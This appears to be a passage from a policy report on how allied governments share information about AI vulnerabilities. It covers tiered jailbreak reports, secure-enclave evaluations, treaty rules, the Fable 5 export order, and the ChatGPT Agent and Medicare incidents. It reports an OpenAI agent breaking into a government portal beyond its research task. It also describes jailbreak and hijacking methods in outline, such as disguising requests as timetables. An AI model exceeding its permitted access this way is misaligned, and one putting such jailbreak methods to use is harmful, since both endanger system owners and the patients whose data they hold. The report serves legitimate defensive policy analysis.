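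Free text is hard for software to sort, however. STIX has no standard fields for the number of messages a jailbreak takes or the share of forbidden questions it gets a model to answer. Users can add fields to both STIX and MISP, but this helps only if recipients adopt the same ones. A common reporting form such as FLARE-AI could supply those shared fields. Even then, software could not reliably block a jailbreak, because attackers can reword it.

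### One jailbreak, three reports

AISI can reach more people by writing several versions of the same report. The first is for the Portuguese institute, and AISI marks it UK OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE.

> Marlow 4 (May release) answers 41 of 50 questions that it normally refuses, across six subjects, when each request is rewritten as a railway timetable over three messages. The finder used the paid programming interface from Canada, with default settings. We attach the prompts. If the timetables are turned back into plain sentences before the safety check, the check blocks 38 of the 41. The finder plans to speak publicly in 90 days.

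This version leaves out the student's name, the dangerous parts of the answers and any sign that a hostile group uses the same trick. The Portuguese testers can still reproduce the flaw, check the mitigation and try the prompts on other models.

The second version is for people who defend networks, in hospitals and elsewhere. AISI labels it TLP:AMBER.

> Changing the layout of a request's text can make Marlow 4 answer it when it should refuse. If you run a service on Marlow 4, install the attached filter, which turns tables, lists and schedules into plain sentences before the safety check. Search your logs from May onward for long messages in these formats and send suspicious ones to your national response team.

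The timetable, the three messages, the success rate and the six subjects are missing. Defenders can install the filter and search their logs, but they cannot test whether the flaw is real or the filter works. The filter covers more formats than it needs to, so that the instruction does not directly reveal that the flaw involves timetables. This creates extra work for the hospital. Its booking system is full of schedules, so staff would have to check that the filter did not garble patients' appointments.

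The third version is for the public, with the label TLP:CLEAR.

> Marlow 4's safeguards have a weakness that may affect services built on the model. Marlow is working on a fix. Organisations that run such services should ask their national cyber agency for a temporary filter. Their customers and patients do not need to do anything.

This notice reveals nothing about the method, but a clinic that neither Marlow nor the government knew about can ask for the filter, and a patient can ask whether a hospital has installed it. Attackers also learn that Marlow 4 has a weakness worth looking for, so AISI might hold back this version of the notice until Marlow has a fix or someone starts using the jailbreak.

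Officials also have to check what a reader could learn by combining the versions, because two notices that each omit a different detail could together reveal everything. Here, the third version adds nothing to the second. AISI should also put the same reference number on all three, since jailbreaks have no CVE numbers.

### Testing a partner's model without revealing the flaw

Suppose a Portuguese developer has its own model, Fado. Officials in Lisbon want to know whether the jailbreak works on it, and AISI does not want to send the prompts.

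AISI could run the test itself. If Fado is an open-weight model, AISI can download it, try the jailbreak on its own computers and tell Lisbon the result. If the weights are secret, AISI would have to send the prompts through the developer's programming interface. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) points out that this shows the prompts to the developer in plain text. The developer can promise to keep no logs, but AISI has to trust the promise. The developer is also unlikely to hand over the weights. They are valuable, and *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) notes that people increasingly see their security as a matter of national security.

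Secure enclaves offer a way around this. An enclave is a sealed-off part of a computer. The computer's chip encrypts everything the enclave holds in memory, so even the computer's owner cannot read it. In the design that Trask and colleagues describe, the test would go roughly like this.

1. AISI or the developer starts an enclave on a rented computer. The chip produces a signed fingerprint of all the software running inside it.
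2. Both sides check that the signature comes from a genuine chip, and that the fingerprint matches the software they agreed on.
3. AISI sends in its prompts and the developer sends in its model, each over an encrypted link.
4. Each side reviews and approves the other's code. Either side may black out parts of its code, but the blacked-out parts may call only functions on an approved list, none of which can send data out.
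5. The enclave runs the test, releases the result to whoever the two sides have chosen, and shuts down.

The result would have to reveal little. If Fado's developer could read the model's answers, a reply laid out as a timetable would reveal the trick. AISI and the developer could agree to release only the success count, such as 30 out of 50 attempts. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes building a similar guarantee into AI processors, so that each side learns only the result.

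From the number, the developer would learn that Fado has a problem but not how to fix it. AISI would still have to reveal the method or send the same broad filter it sent to the hospitals. Secret testing is therefore most useful for deciding whom to tell, because AISI can keep the prompts to itself if Fado resists the jailbreak.

### Comparing lists of flaws

Two governments may only want to know whether they already have the same flaw on record. Private set intersection lets them compare their lists of flaws and learn only which entries appear on both.

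In a simplified example, each side turns a prompt into a number by counting its letters. Britain picks 3 as its secret and Portugal picks 5. Each side raises its prompt's number to the power of its secret, divides by 23 and keeps the remainder. They swap remainders, repeat the calculation on what they received using their own secrets, and compare the results. Since (x³)⁵ equals (x⁵)³, identical prompts always produce the same result, and neither side has shown the other its prompt.

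| Held by | Prompt | Letters | After the holder's secret | After both secrets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Reply as a timetable | 17 | 14 | 15 |
| Portugal | Reply as a timetable | 17 | 21 | 15 |
| Portugal | Answer as a timetable | 18 | 3 | 4 |

The first two prompts match at 15. The third uses the same trick, but one changed word lowers the match to 4, so the comparison misses it. If Portugal held only the third prompt, the two governments would conclude that they had nothing in common.

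Real systems use very large numbers and much better fingerprints than a letter count, which would also match any unrelated 17-letter prompt. This makes them secure, but no better at recognising a reworded prompt, because changing a single letter completely changes a good fingerprint.

The two governments could instead compare agreed descriptions of their flaws, such as "Marlow 4, disguised request, several messages", which would stay the same if someone reworded the prompt. But a short list of possible descriptions is easy to guess. If the governments used the 31 classes of AI vulnerability that Alhajjar and colleagues identified, Britain's partner could submit all 31 and learn which ones were on the British list. Each side would have to limit how many entries the other could submit, and trust that the entries were genuine.

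Governments can also pool totals without showing each other their own figures. The Government Digital Service's *Using privacy enhancing technologies to enable international data sharing* (2025) describes a pilot in which an enclave adds up two sites' figures so that neither site sees the other's. The system then adds random noise and hides any total below five. If Britain and Portugal counted timetable attacks on hospitals this way, the system would hide the total for the first four attacks, when a warning might help most.

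### Trials and routine use

In 2024, AISI tested an enclave with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that makes software for this kind of work. Neither AISI nor Anthropic put real secrets into it. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, reports that GPT-2, an old public model, stood in for Anthropic's models, and five rows of a biology dataset stood in for AISI's confidential tests. Agreeing on the test and running it took 28 minutes with everyone on one call. Computation took just over a minute of that, and human steps took the rest.

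The first trials with real secrets on both sides took place in 2026. Google DeepMind announced them that August in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026). AVERI, an institute that evaluates AI models, tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with unpublished prompts on weapons, cyberattacks, self-harm and other dangers. The Singapore AI Safety Institute then used its own private prompts to look for content that would be harmful in Singapore. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, Google could see neither the prompts nor the answers. The Singapore trial is close to what AISI would need to do with Fado, because a government institute tested a foreign company's proprietary model without showing the company its questions.

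However, the protection in these trials was weaker than the design allows. An enclave keeps a user's data secret as long as the cloud provider and the chip maker do not work together to extract it. Here the cloud provider was Google, whose model was being tested. Google's services also signed and verified the attestation report, which contains the software's fingerprint. And because Google could not easily replace all its proprietary code, AVERI had to accept some code it could not inspect. Nothing suggests that Google abused this position, but an institute with a dangerous jailbreak would probably want a different cloud provider and an independent check. The model also ran on a single processor, and the 2026 paper leaves larger models, which need many processors, to future work.

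Legal work may delay such tests more than computing does. *Double Blind Evals* names legal agreements and code review as the main bottleneck. By contrast, an earlier OpenMined pilot, in which outside researchers studied data from the video site Dailymotion, needed no extensive legal review because the researchers never saw the data, according to *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems* (2025). The stakes may explain the difference, since Dailymotion was protecting records of video recommendations and Google was protecting a commercial model.

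NIST and OpenMined are researching evaluations that protect both sides' secrets, and NIST expects the work to inform voluntary standards. No government has publicly reported using an enclave or private set intersection to compare AI flaws with another government.

### Whether originator control stops warnings

The obvious objection to originator control is that the people in danger usually have no say in whether the information is shared. If officials in Lisbon have only the first version of the report, a private hospital that runs Marlow 4 has to wait while the officials seek permission back up the chain to the student.

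But Lisbon might never have received the report without originator control. Marlow shared the jailbreak only on conditions, and an intelligence service with a source to protect would do the same. Judging the objection fairly means comparing a controlled report with whatever the originator would have sent without the control, which may be nothing.

The sender can avoid much of the problem by consenting in advance. For example, AISI could state on the report that Portugal may, without asking, give the filter to any hospital that runs Marlow 4. The Portuguese treaty lets the sender set conditions like this, and a TLP:AMBER label does much the same for unclassified reports. The EU–UK agreement normally requires the sender's consent case by case, but the two sides can agree procedures for releasing whole categories of information. Filters and other mitigations for AI flaws would be a sensible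 category, though there is no public sign that anyone has proposed it.

Advance consent covers only the cases that the sender foresaw. If the next victim is a water company, officials in Lisbon have to ask again. An emergency-release clause would cover unforeseen cases by letting the recipient warn people first and explain to the sender afterwards. Executive Order 13526, which governs classified information in the United States, has such a clause. It allows the head of an agency to disclose classified information to people without clearances when necessary to respond to an imminent threat to life or to defend the homeland.

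Neither the Portuguese treaty nor the EU–UK agreement has an equivalent. The closest rule in the Portuguese treaty applies when someone requests the information or the law obliges the recipient to release it. The recipient must then notify the sender immediately and consult it in writing before deciding. Portugal could perhaps rely on this rule if its law required it to warn hospitals about known dangers.

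An emergency clause would probably apply late, because a jailbreak that nobody has yet used against a hospital is hard to call an imminent threat to life. A looser clause would apply sooner, but it would make originators more reluctant to share. A time limit might work better. For example, if AISI had not answered within 24 hours, Portugal could release the filter but not the prompts. The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision on the security rules for protecting EU classified information* (2013) offers a weak precedent, since it has the Council take over the originator's responsibility when nobody can identify the originator. An originator who is known but fails to reply is a different case, though it leaves the hospital in much the same position.

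The objection is therefore strong for mitigations but weak for the jailbreak itself. The hospital does not need the student's prompts, and every extra copy could leak. It does need the filter, and AISI reveals little by letting Portugal share it freely, provided that AISI has made the filter broad enough to hide how the jailbreak works. Some flaws will have no such filter. If the only mitigation reveals the jailbreak, officials must again choose between the hospital's safety and everyone else's.

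## How allied governments share information in practice

Britain's treaty with Portugal sets out how Portugal must protect details of the timetable jailbreak, but it does not require Britain to send them. Most of the arrangements that allies use for AI likewise set rules for protecting information without requiring anyone to share it. Of those in the table, only the EU's law requires anyone to pass on information about a flaw.

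| Arrangement | Members | Legal force | Kind of information | Public evidence of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreements between two institutes | AISI with CAISI (2024) and with Australia's institute (2026) | None | Research, test results, views on risks and capabilities | Joint British and American tests; little yet with Australia |
| The Network | Nine countries and the EU | None | Methods of evaluation | Joint tests and a list of agreed practices |
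| Five Eyes cyber agencies | Australia, Canada, New Zealand, Britain, the United States | An intelligence agreement whose current terms are secret; public statements bind nobody | Intelligence in private, general warnings in public | Joint statements; nothing public on AI flaws |
| Cyber Resilience Act | EU member states and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency | Binding EU law | Flaws that attackers are exploiting, and severe incidents | Reporting began in September 2026 |

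### Agreements between two institutes

The British and American governments signed a memorandum of understanding on AI testing in April 2024. In British practice, such a memorandum records what the two sides intend and creates no legal duty. The governments announced that their institutes would share information about the capabilities and risks of AI models, exchange technical research and test at least one publicly available model together.

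In late 2024, the two institutes tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and then OpenAI's o1, before the companies released them. Each institute ran its own tests, and they published the results together. The American testers attacked Claude's safeguards with public jailbreaks, most of which worked. The reports therefore show that the institutes coordinated their work, but not that either gave the other a secret jailbreak.

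Britain seems to have contributed more to the partnership lately. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* notes that OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that Britain's AISI found and none from CAISI, its American counterpart. This is weak evidence on its own, because CAISI may prefer to keep its findings out of public documents, and it did find two flaws in ChatGPT Agent in 2025. But CAISI also receives only $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). CAISI has also stopped publishing its reports on AI systems, and in August Congress began asking why. It is not publicly known whether British officials still receive those reports privately.

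Australia created its own AI safety institute and signed a memorandum with Britain in May 2026. According to IT Pro's *UK and Australia agree to work more closely on AI security*, the two sides plan to share insights into AI capabilities, research emerging risks, develop good testing practice and exchange staff. The staff exchanges may be the most useful part for sharing information about flaws, since response teams have found that trust starts between individuals. A British tester who has worked in Canberra knows whom to call and has some idea of how well the office there keeps secrets. The memorandum is too new to judge. It could not have done much about the OpenAI agent that got into Services Australia's data in June, because OpenAI was the one that knew about the incident.

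Britain has since added more partners. AISI published a joint statement with Germany on 30 June. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026), from October, promises more sharing of information on the risks and capabilities of frontier AI and says the two countries will explore coordinated evaluations. The Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* followed in November. It says the two sides will share practices on AI security partly through their national cyber agencies, which are more used to handling dangerous details than most AI testers are.

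The phrase "information on frontier AI risks" could cover the timetable jailbreak, but the published summaries don't specify that it does. They also don't mention deadlines, handling rules or what happens when a developer objects. An official in Ottawa could cite the partnership when asking for the jailbreak, but could not require anyone to share it.

### The network of ten

The Network has a wider membership: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. In their founding statement of November 2024, the members anticipated joint testing exercises and sharing results from their own evaluations "as appropriate". Each member can therefore decide what to share.

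The joint tests did not require members to share secrets. In the first, American, British and Singaporean experts led a trial on Llama 3.1, a model whose weights Meta had already published. Later rounds tested how models behave in different languages and as agents. The members mostly wanted to know why two laboratories testing the same model can get different results. Such differences are an obstacle to sharing information about flaws. If testers in Tokyo count a vague answer as a refusal and testers in London count it as a successful jailbreak, a report that a jailbreak works on 41 of 50 questions will mean different things to them.

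In December 2025 the members met in San Diego and dropped "safety" from the Network's name. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* describes the change as a new focus on the science of measurement, with Britain as coordinator. The American account is more political. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) says that CAISI takes part to advance practices that "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", and that it will keep advocating for US interests.

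Neither account mentions unpublished vulnerabilities, but that is only weak evidence against a secret exchange, since a press release probably wouldn't mention one. Stronger reasons for doubt are that the members haven't agreed on what evaluators should share or published common rules for protecting it, and that Thurnherr advised against sending sensitive findings to the whole group. The United States may have a further reason to hold back. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, quoted in TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, thinks Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. If so, a British-led network that depends on early access to American models could look like an attempt to govern American technology from abroad.

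Members may still share information about vulnerabilities bilaterally. Two officials who met at a Network workshop can use any private channel their governments have, and nobody would record the exchange as the Network's work.

### The Five Eyes

Five Eyes cooperation grew out of a 1946 agreement between Britain and the United States on communications intelligence, which the two governments made public in 2010. Exchange was unrestricted under the agreement unless one side asked for an exclusion and the other agreed. The current terms are secret, but if a similar default survives, partners share intelligence unless they have a reason to withhold it, whereas AI institutes need a reason to share a finding.

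The same jailbreak could therefore be shared in two very different ways, depending on who finds it. If AISI's testers discover the timetable trick, they may need Marlow's consent before telling anyone abroad. If GCHQ reads about it in a hostile group's messages, its report could go to the US National Security Agency as a matter of routine, subject to originator control. The Americans might then know about the flaw in a British model before AISI had permission to tell them. There is no public record of this happening with an AI flaw.

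The alliance's cyber agencies also issue joint public warnings. On 22 June 2026 they published a three-page statement on frontier AI. They forecast that AI would transform both attack and defence in cyberspace, and wrote, "The timeline is not years, it is months" (Reuters, *‘Five Eyes’ intelligence alliance warns*, 2026). Reuters found the statement light on details. Most of it repeated standard advice, such as patching software quickly and keeping systems offline unless they need to be online. The agencies also urged defenders to use AI to find weaknesses sooner and respond faster to incidents.

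The shared text shows that five agencies could agree on how serious the threat was. They may have compared secret evidence, or they may have had the same public test results as everyone else. The text also came at an awkward time, ten days after one of the five governments had barred citizens of the other four from using two of the most capable models for defensive work.

### What the Cyber Resilience Act requires

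The EU, by contrast, made reporting compulsory. The Cyber Resilience Act covers "products with digital elements", meaning hardware and software sold in the EU, including any remote processing they need to work. Article 14 requires manufacturers to report a vulnerability once there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited it. They must also report severe incidents that affect a product's security.

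Suppose Marlow sells a desktop assistant across Europe through a representative in Dublin, and criminals use prompt injection to steal files through it.

1. Within 24 hours of learning about the attacks, Marlow sends an early warning through a single EU platform. Ireland's national response team and ENISA receive it at the same time.
2. Within 72 hours, Marlow adds general information about the flaw, how attackers exploit it and what Marlow and its users can do. It also states how sensitive it considers the information.
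3. Under Article 16, the Irish team passes the report without delay to the response teams of other member states where the assistant is on sale, including Portugal's.
4. Marlow tells affected users about the flaw and, where necessary, how to protect themselves.
5. Within 14 days of a fix or workaround becoming available, Marlow sends a final report on the flaw's severity and effects, with anything it knows about the attackers.

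Lisbon gets the warning without asking Marlow, the finder or the Irish government for permission. None of the other arrangements offers that.

The Irish team can delay step 3 in exceptional circumstances, particularly if Marlow asks. It needs justified cybersecurity grounds and may wait only as long as strictly necessary. It must immediately tell ENISA why it is delaying and when it expects to share the report. A coordinated disclosure that is still under way can justify a delay. In "particularly exceptional" cases, even ENISA is told at first only that a report exists, which product it concerns, the general nature of the exploit and that someone has raised security grounds. Marlow can trigger this by indicating, for example, that attackers have exploited the flaw only in Ireland, or that spreading the details would itself create an imminent high risk. If ENISA sees a systemic risk to the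 EU's market, it recommends that the Irish team share the full report.

These exceptions assume that the danger of sharing will pass. A jailbreak with no complete fix could justify delay for months, and it isn't obvious when the delay would stop being "strictly necessary".

It is also unclear how far the Act covers AI. A model built into a desktop program is probably covered as part of the product, but a chatbot that people use only through a website may well not be. Article 15 allows, but does not require, companies and individuals to report flaws that nobody has misused yet, such as the student's jailbreak.

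Under Article 71 of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, as adopted in 2024, the duty to report in Article 14 applies from 11 September 2026. Most of the Act, including fines of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, applies from 11 December 2027. Manufacturers will therefore have a duty to report for 15 months before the Act's main penalty for failing to do so applies. Article 16, which sets up the platform that Article 14 relies on, is not listed among the early provisions either. Reports are shared automatically only within the EU, so if the criminals move on to hospitals in Manchester or Toronto, someone has to decide to warn those hospitals.

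### Early access to Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not release it to the public because it feared the model could find and exploit security flaws in networks worldwide. AISI was the only government body outside the United States to get the model for safety testing, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

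AISI published results within six days of the announcement. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the institute's simulated 32-step attack on a company network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. AISI could publish this finding because it showed a dangerous capability without revealing how to bypass anyone's safeguards. Foreign officials could use it to judge how soon their own hospitals and banks might face such attacks.

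Allied governments evidently wanted to learn more. Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026) reports that Liz Kendall, then Britain's technology secretary, said many countries were "extremely interested" in learning from AISI's work. She named France, Germany and Canada as partners. All three have close ties to the United States, and Canada belongs to the Five Eyes, so an alliance with Washington was evidently not enough to get a government into the test.

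Anthropic has not explained publicly why it chose Britain. A likely reason is that AISI had spent two years finding flaws in Anthropic's safeguards and reporting them to the company, with no publicly known leaks. Unlike most institutes, AISI could also offer something valuable in return.

What AISI told other governments in private is unknown. The New York Times reports that AISI shares much of its research only with certain government agencies and companies, but the newspaper does not name any foreign ones. AISI works with Britain's national security agencies, and its interim director at the time, Adam Beaumont, came from GCHQ. Those agencies could have passed AISI's findings to the other Five Eyes members, if Anthropic's terms allowed it.

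### The order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released two successors on 9 June. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against cyber misuse. Mythos 5 used the same underlying model with fewer safeguards and was available only to vetted partners in Anthropic's Project Glasswing for defensive work.

At 5:21 p.m. Washington time on 12 June, Anthropic received a government directive to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own employees. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately, so it switched both models off for everyone. The directive's legal basis was a licence requirement under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, according to *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), a letter from Rep. Liccardo's office. The letter says this appears to be a significant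 new use of export controls.

The government's public account is short. City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* reports that officials feared users could jailbreak Fable 5 and reach the stronger cyber capabilities of Mythos 5. That fear was reasonable in principle, since only the safeguards separated the two models. But officials do not appear to have published technical evidence that the jailbreak gave users access to those capabilities.

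Anthropic disputed the directive the same day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company complained that the directive gave no specific details and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. It described the jailbreak as essentially asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. It said the demonstration it had seen turned up a few minor, known flaws that other public models could find without a jailbreak. Anthropic argued that no developer could release a new model if regulators applied this standard to everyone.

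Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published on 30 June, added that the finding came from researchers at Amazon and that, in one case, Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic said that all eight other models it tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. If that is right, the jailbreak gave attackers nothing new, but Anthropic ran the test itself and had good reason to want that result. The company also reports that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong, which gives it some support from inside the government that issued the order.

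Security specialists mostly worried about the effect on defenders. Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, organised an open letter asking the administration to reverse the restrictions. Nearly 150 security leaders had signed by 16 June, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). The signatories argued that the order would slow the people who find and fix software flaws before attackers use them. AI Village, which helped draft the letter, accepts in *On Fable and Export Controls* (2026) that states may regulate their companies but asks for a more grounded and transparent process.

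SC Media's *100-plus cyber leaders, experts urge feds not to block Fable access* reports that Zack Korman, who co-founded an AI security company, found the letter's statements contradictory. He also noted that most defenders could not use Mythos anyway, because Project Glasswing was exclusive. This weakens the letter's complaint about Mythos 5 much more than its complaint about Fable 5, which had been on general sale.

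*US Limits on Anthropic Fable AI Could Hurt Cybersecurity* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that Peter Swire, a former adviser to Presidents Clinton and Obama, thought the administration had used export controls because it wanted to block everyone, Americans included. He also thought the United States harms its own security when its allies' critical infrastructure loses the best defensive tools. If Swire is right about the motive, the order is weaker evidence of distrust of allies than its wording suggests. Allies still had no way around it. Downing Street spent the weekend asking for a British exemption, but Washington's answer was "zero chance", according to an anonymous source quoted in TNW's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*.

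The restrictions ended in two steps. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", as the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, called them in a letter described by Fortune (2026). All these partners were American, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). On 30 June the government lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new filter that it says blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, though it also stops more harmless coding requests.

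Under Lutnick's conditions, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, cooperate with the US government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity to the government, according to DW. The Commerce Department can reimpose the restrictions if Anthropic falls short or circumstances change.

### What allies knew about the jailbreak

AISI had attacked Fable 5's safeguards before release, alongside the US government and private testers. It would therefore have been well placed to judge whether Amazon's technique was serious.

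It is not public whether anyone asked. No government has said that Washington told allies about the jailbreak before issuing the order, or gave them the Amazon report afterwards. Britain's weekend of lobbying suggests that it had not agreed to the order in advance, although it may have been warned. The directive gave Anthropic no specifics, and it would be odd if allied institutes had learned more than the company that had to fix the flaw. But officials could have used intelligence channels to share details they did not want to put in a letter to a private firm.

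The order may also have made the jailbreak harder to share in a way that allies could check. As publicly described, it restricted access to the models and did not forbid American officials to tell an ally about the technique. But an ally's testers are foreign nationals, and both models were switched off. Unless the testers had special access that nobody has disclosed, they would have had to rely on the American description for more than two weeks without checking it on those models. They could still have tried the technique on other models, as Anthropic did to argue that it was harmless.

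A common measure of severity would have helped here. Anthropic and other companies have since drawn up a scale that rates a jailbreak by how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it enables, how much skill it needs, and how easily someone could find it. Officials could send an ally those four scores without the prompt, though the ally would still have to trust whoever did the scoring. If Anthropic's account is accurate, Amazon's technique would score low on the first measure, and an ally who saw that would have asked why the models were off.

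The settlement favours the United States in future cases. In a passage on partnership with the US government, Anthropic promised to notify "appropriate government counterparts" of significant jailbreaks, share its new safeguards for testing and join the government's clearinghouse for vulnerabilities. It made no similar public promise to Britain or anyone else. AISI may have its own agreement that covers this. Most other allies would depend on Washington to pass warnings on.

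The EU fared worst. According to Chatham House, Anthropic offered it access to Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiation, but the EU lost that access within days because of the order. ENISA did not begin testing Mythos 5 until September.

### Whether Britain kept its access

Britain's position became less secure after the summer. TNW, citing the Financial Times, reported that Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without first giving it to AISI, although comparable American organisations had it. AISI later confirmed in a published letter that Anthropic had said no organisation outside the United States had access to the model, but the company has not explained why.

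The problem seemed to spread towards the end of the month. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, relayed reports that AISI would not get new models from either company. According to Bloomberg, in NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*, this was because the Trump administration had told both companies to withhold their models until American authorities judged them secure. That instruction went further than an executive order of 2 June, which RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* describes as already including plans for a voluntary preview of the most powerful models for the US government alone, before any other trusted partner saw them.

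In October, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that AISI was again testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. British ministers had never confirmed that the institute had lost access more widely. Asked whether the arrangement would last, Narayan said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (The Indian Express, *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*). *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) makes the same point about the companies, since AISI relies on their goodwill.

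Washington seems to have shown twice in four months that it could cut off its closest ally and decide alone when to relent. Britain offered more than any other partner, with a larger institute than the American one and a long list of flaws found in American models, but this did not protect it in June or September. There is also some evidence that Mythos 5.1 was an exception. AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release that same September, and in December it published results for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, which had solved its hardest cyberattack test.

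It also matters for Britain's own partners, because much of what Canada or Norway might hope to learn from AISI concerns American models, which AISI sees on terms that American companies set and the White House can influence. In The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test*, AISI says the two Astra models can probably do more than it has reported. The article does not say whether the Canadian or Norwegian government received a fuller account.

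## Whether sharing speeds up incident response

Sharing details of a flaw with an ally always risks a leak, so it should bring a benefit. The usual claim is that a warning lets the ally respond faster. The time saved depends on which part of the response would otherwise have been slow.

### Five stages of a response

The table divides the response to an AI incident into five stages. In the invented example, nobody has warned the Lisbon hospital, and attackers use the timetable jailbreak to make its booking assistant reveal other patients' appointments.

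| Stage | It ends when | In Lisbon | What a foreign warning could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Someone notices that something is wrong | Day 6: a patient complains | Tell staff what to search for |
| Recognition | Someone works out which AI system is responsible, and how | Day 9: a technician finds timetables in the logs | Supply the explanation |
| Notification | The people who can act know | Day 11: the hospital reaches Portugal's response team | Reach them first |
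| Containment | The harm stops | Day 12: the hospital installs a filter | Include the filter |
| Repair | The developer has fixed the flaw as well as it can | Day 40: Marlow finishes retraining the model | Very little, since Marlow already knows about the flaw |

If a British warning that includes the filter arrives on day 2, the hospital can install the filter on day 3 instead of day 12. Learning the cause sooner saves seven of those nine days, and not having to ask anyone for a remedy saves the other two. The stages can also overlap or change order. For example, the hospital could switch off the assistant on day 6 without knowing why it misbehaved.

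The head start that a warning can give a victim is V − (A + d), where A is the day a partner government learns of the problem, d is the number of days it takes to pass the warning on, and V is the day the victim would have found out anyway. If the result is negative, there is no head start. A government cannot warn anyone about a problem it does not know about, however good its channels are, so in real cases it matters most when any government first knew.

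### The flaws in ChatGPT Agent

In 2025, CAISI's testers found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer on a user's behalf. CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments* reports that OpenAI's engineers first thought other defences made the flaws useless to an attacker. The testers then combined the flaws with a known hijacking technique, which corrupts the information an agent uses to decide what to do, and took over another user's agent about half the time. An attacker could have controlled the systems the agent could reach in that session and impersonated the user on websites where the user had logged in.

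OpenAI says it fixed the flaws within one business day after CAISI reported them. The flaws may have existed for much longer before that.

CAISI probably saved the most time by showing OpenAI that the flaws were serious. OpenAI's engineers might have left two flaws that seemed useless to an attacker alone for months, but a working attack was hard to dismiss. A sanitised report without the attack would have been much less persuasive.

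Telling allies first would have gained little in this case. OpenAI runs the product itself, so its fix could protect users in Australia as quickly as users in the United States. AI Security Institute staff described their collaboration with CAISI as successful, but did not mention in their post whether CAISI told them about these two flaws. If OpenAI had needed three months for the fix, foreign agencies would have had much more reason to want a warning, because they could have stopped using the product in the meantime.

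### The Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal that Services Australia runs for Medicare, the public health insurance programme. The agent found that the server would carry out instructions sent through its public reporting page without a password. It read parts of the portal's program files and settings, obtained a list of files and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent saw patient records. This was an AI incident, but the agent exploited an ordinary software vulnerability.

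Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the response from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released in November. The table uses Australian dates, so the breach falls on 19 June.

| Date | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident after reviewing past activity | 54 |
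| 10 September | OpenAI emails a Services Australia inbox for security tips from the public | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia's staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | Staff confirm the hole, tell the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the country's cyber intelligence agency, and take the portal offline | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute hear about the breach | 92 |
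| 24 September | The government tells the public | 97 |

No ally could have warned Australia in the first 54 days unless that ally had found the breach itself. Australia's systems had missed it, and the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, wanted investigators to find out why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). OpenAI found the breach only because the Hugging Face attack in July had prompted the company to search billions of past agent runs. By the time of an Australian parliamentary hearing that autumn, it was spending more than $500,000 a day on this kind of review. A foreign government could not have searched the runs itself, because OpenAI holds the records.

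OpenAI then waited 29 days because it wanted to understand more of the facts first, its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told the hearing. He now thought it better to tell people early, even with partial information, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. Kwon also agreed that the breach might never have become known without OpenAI's email.

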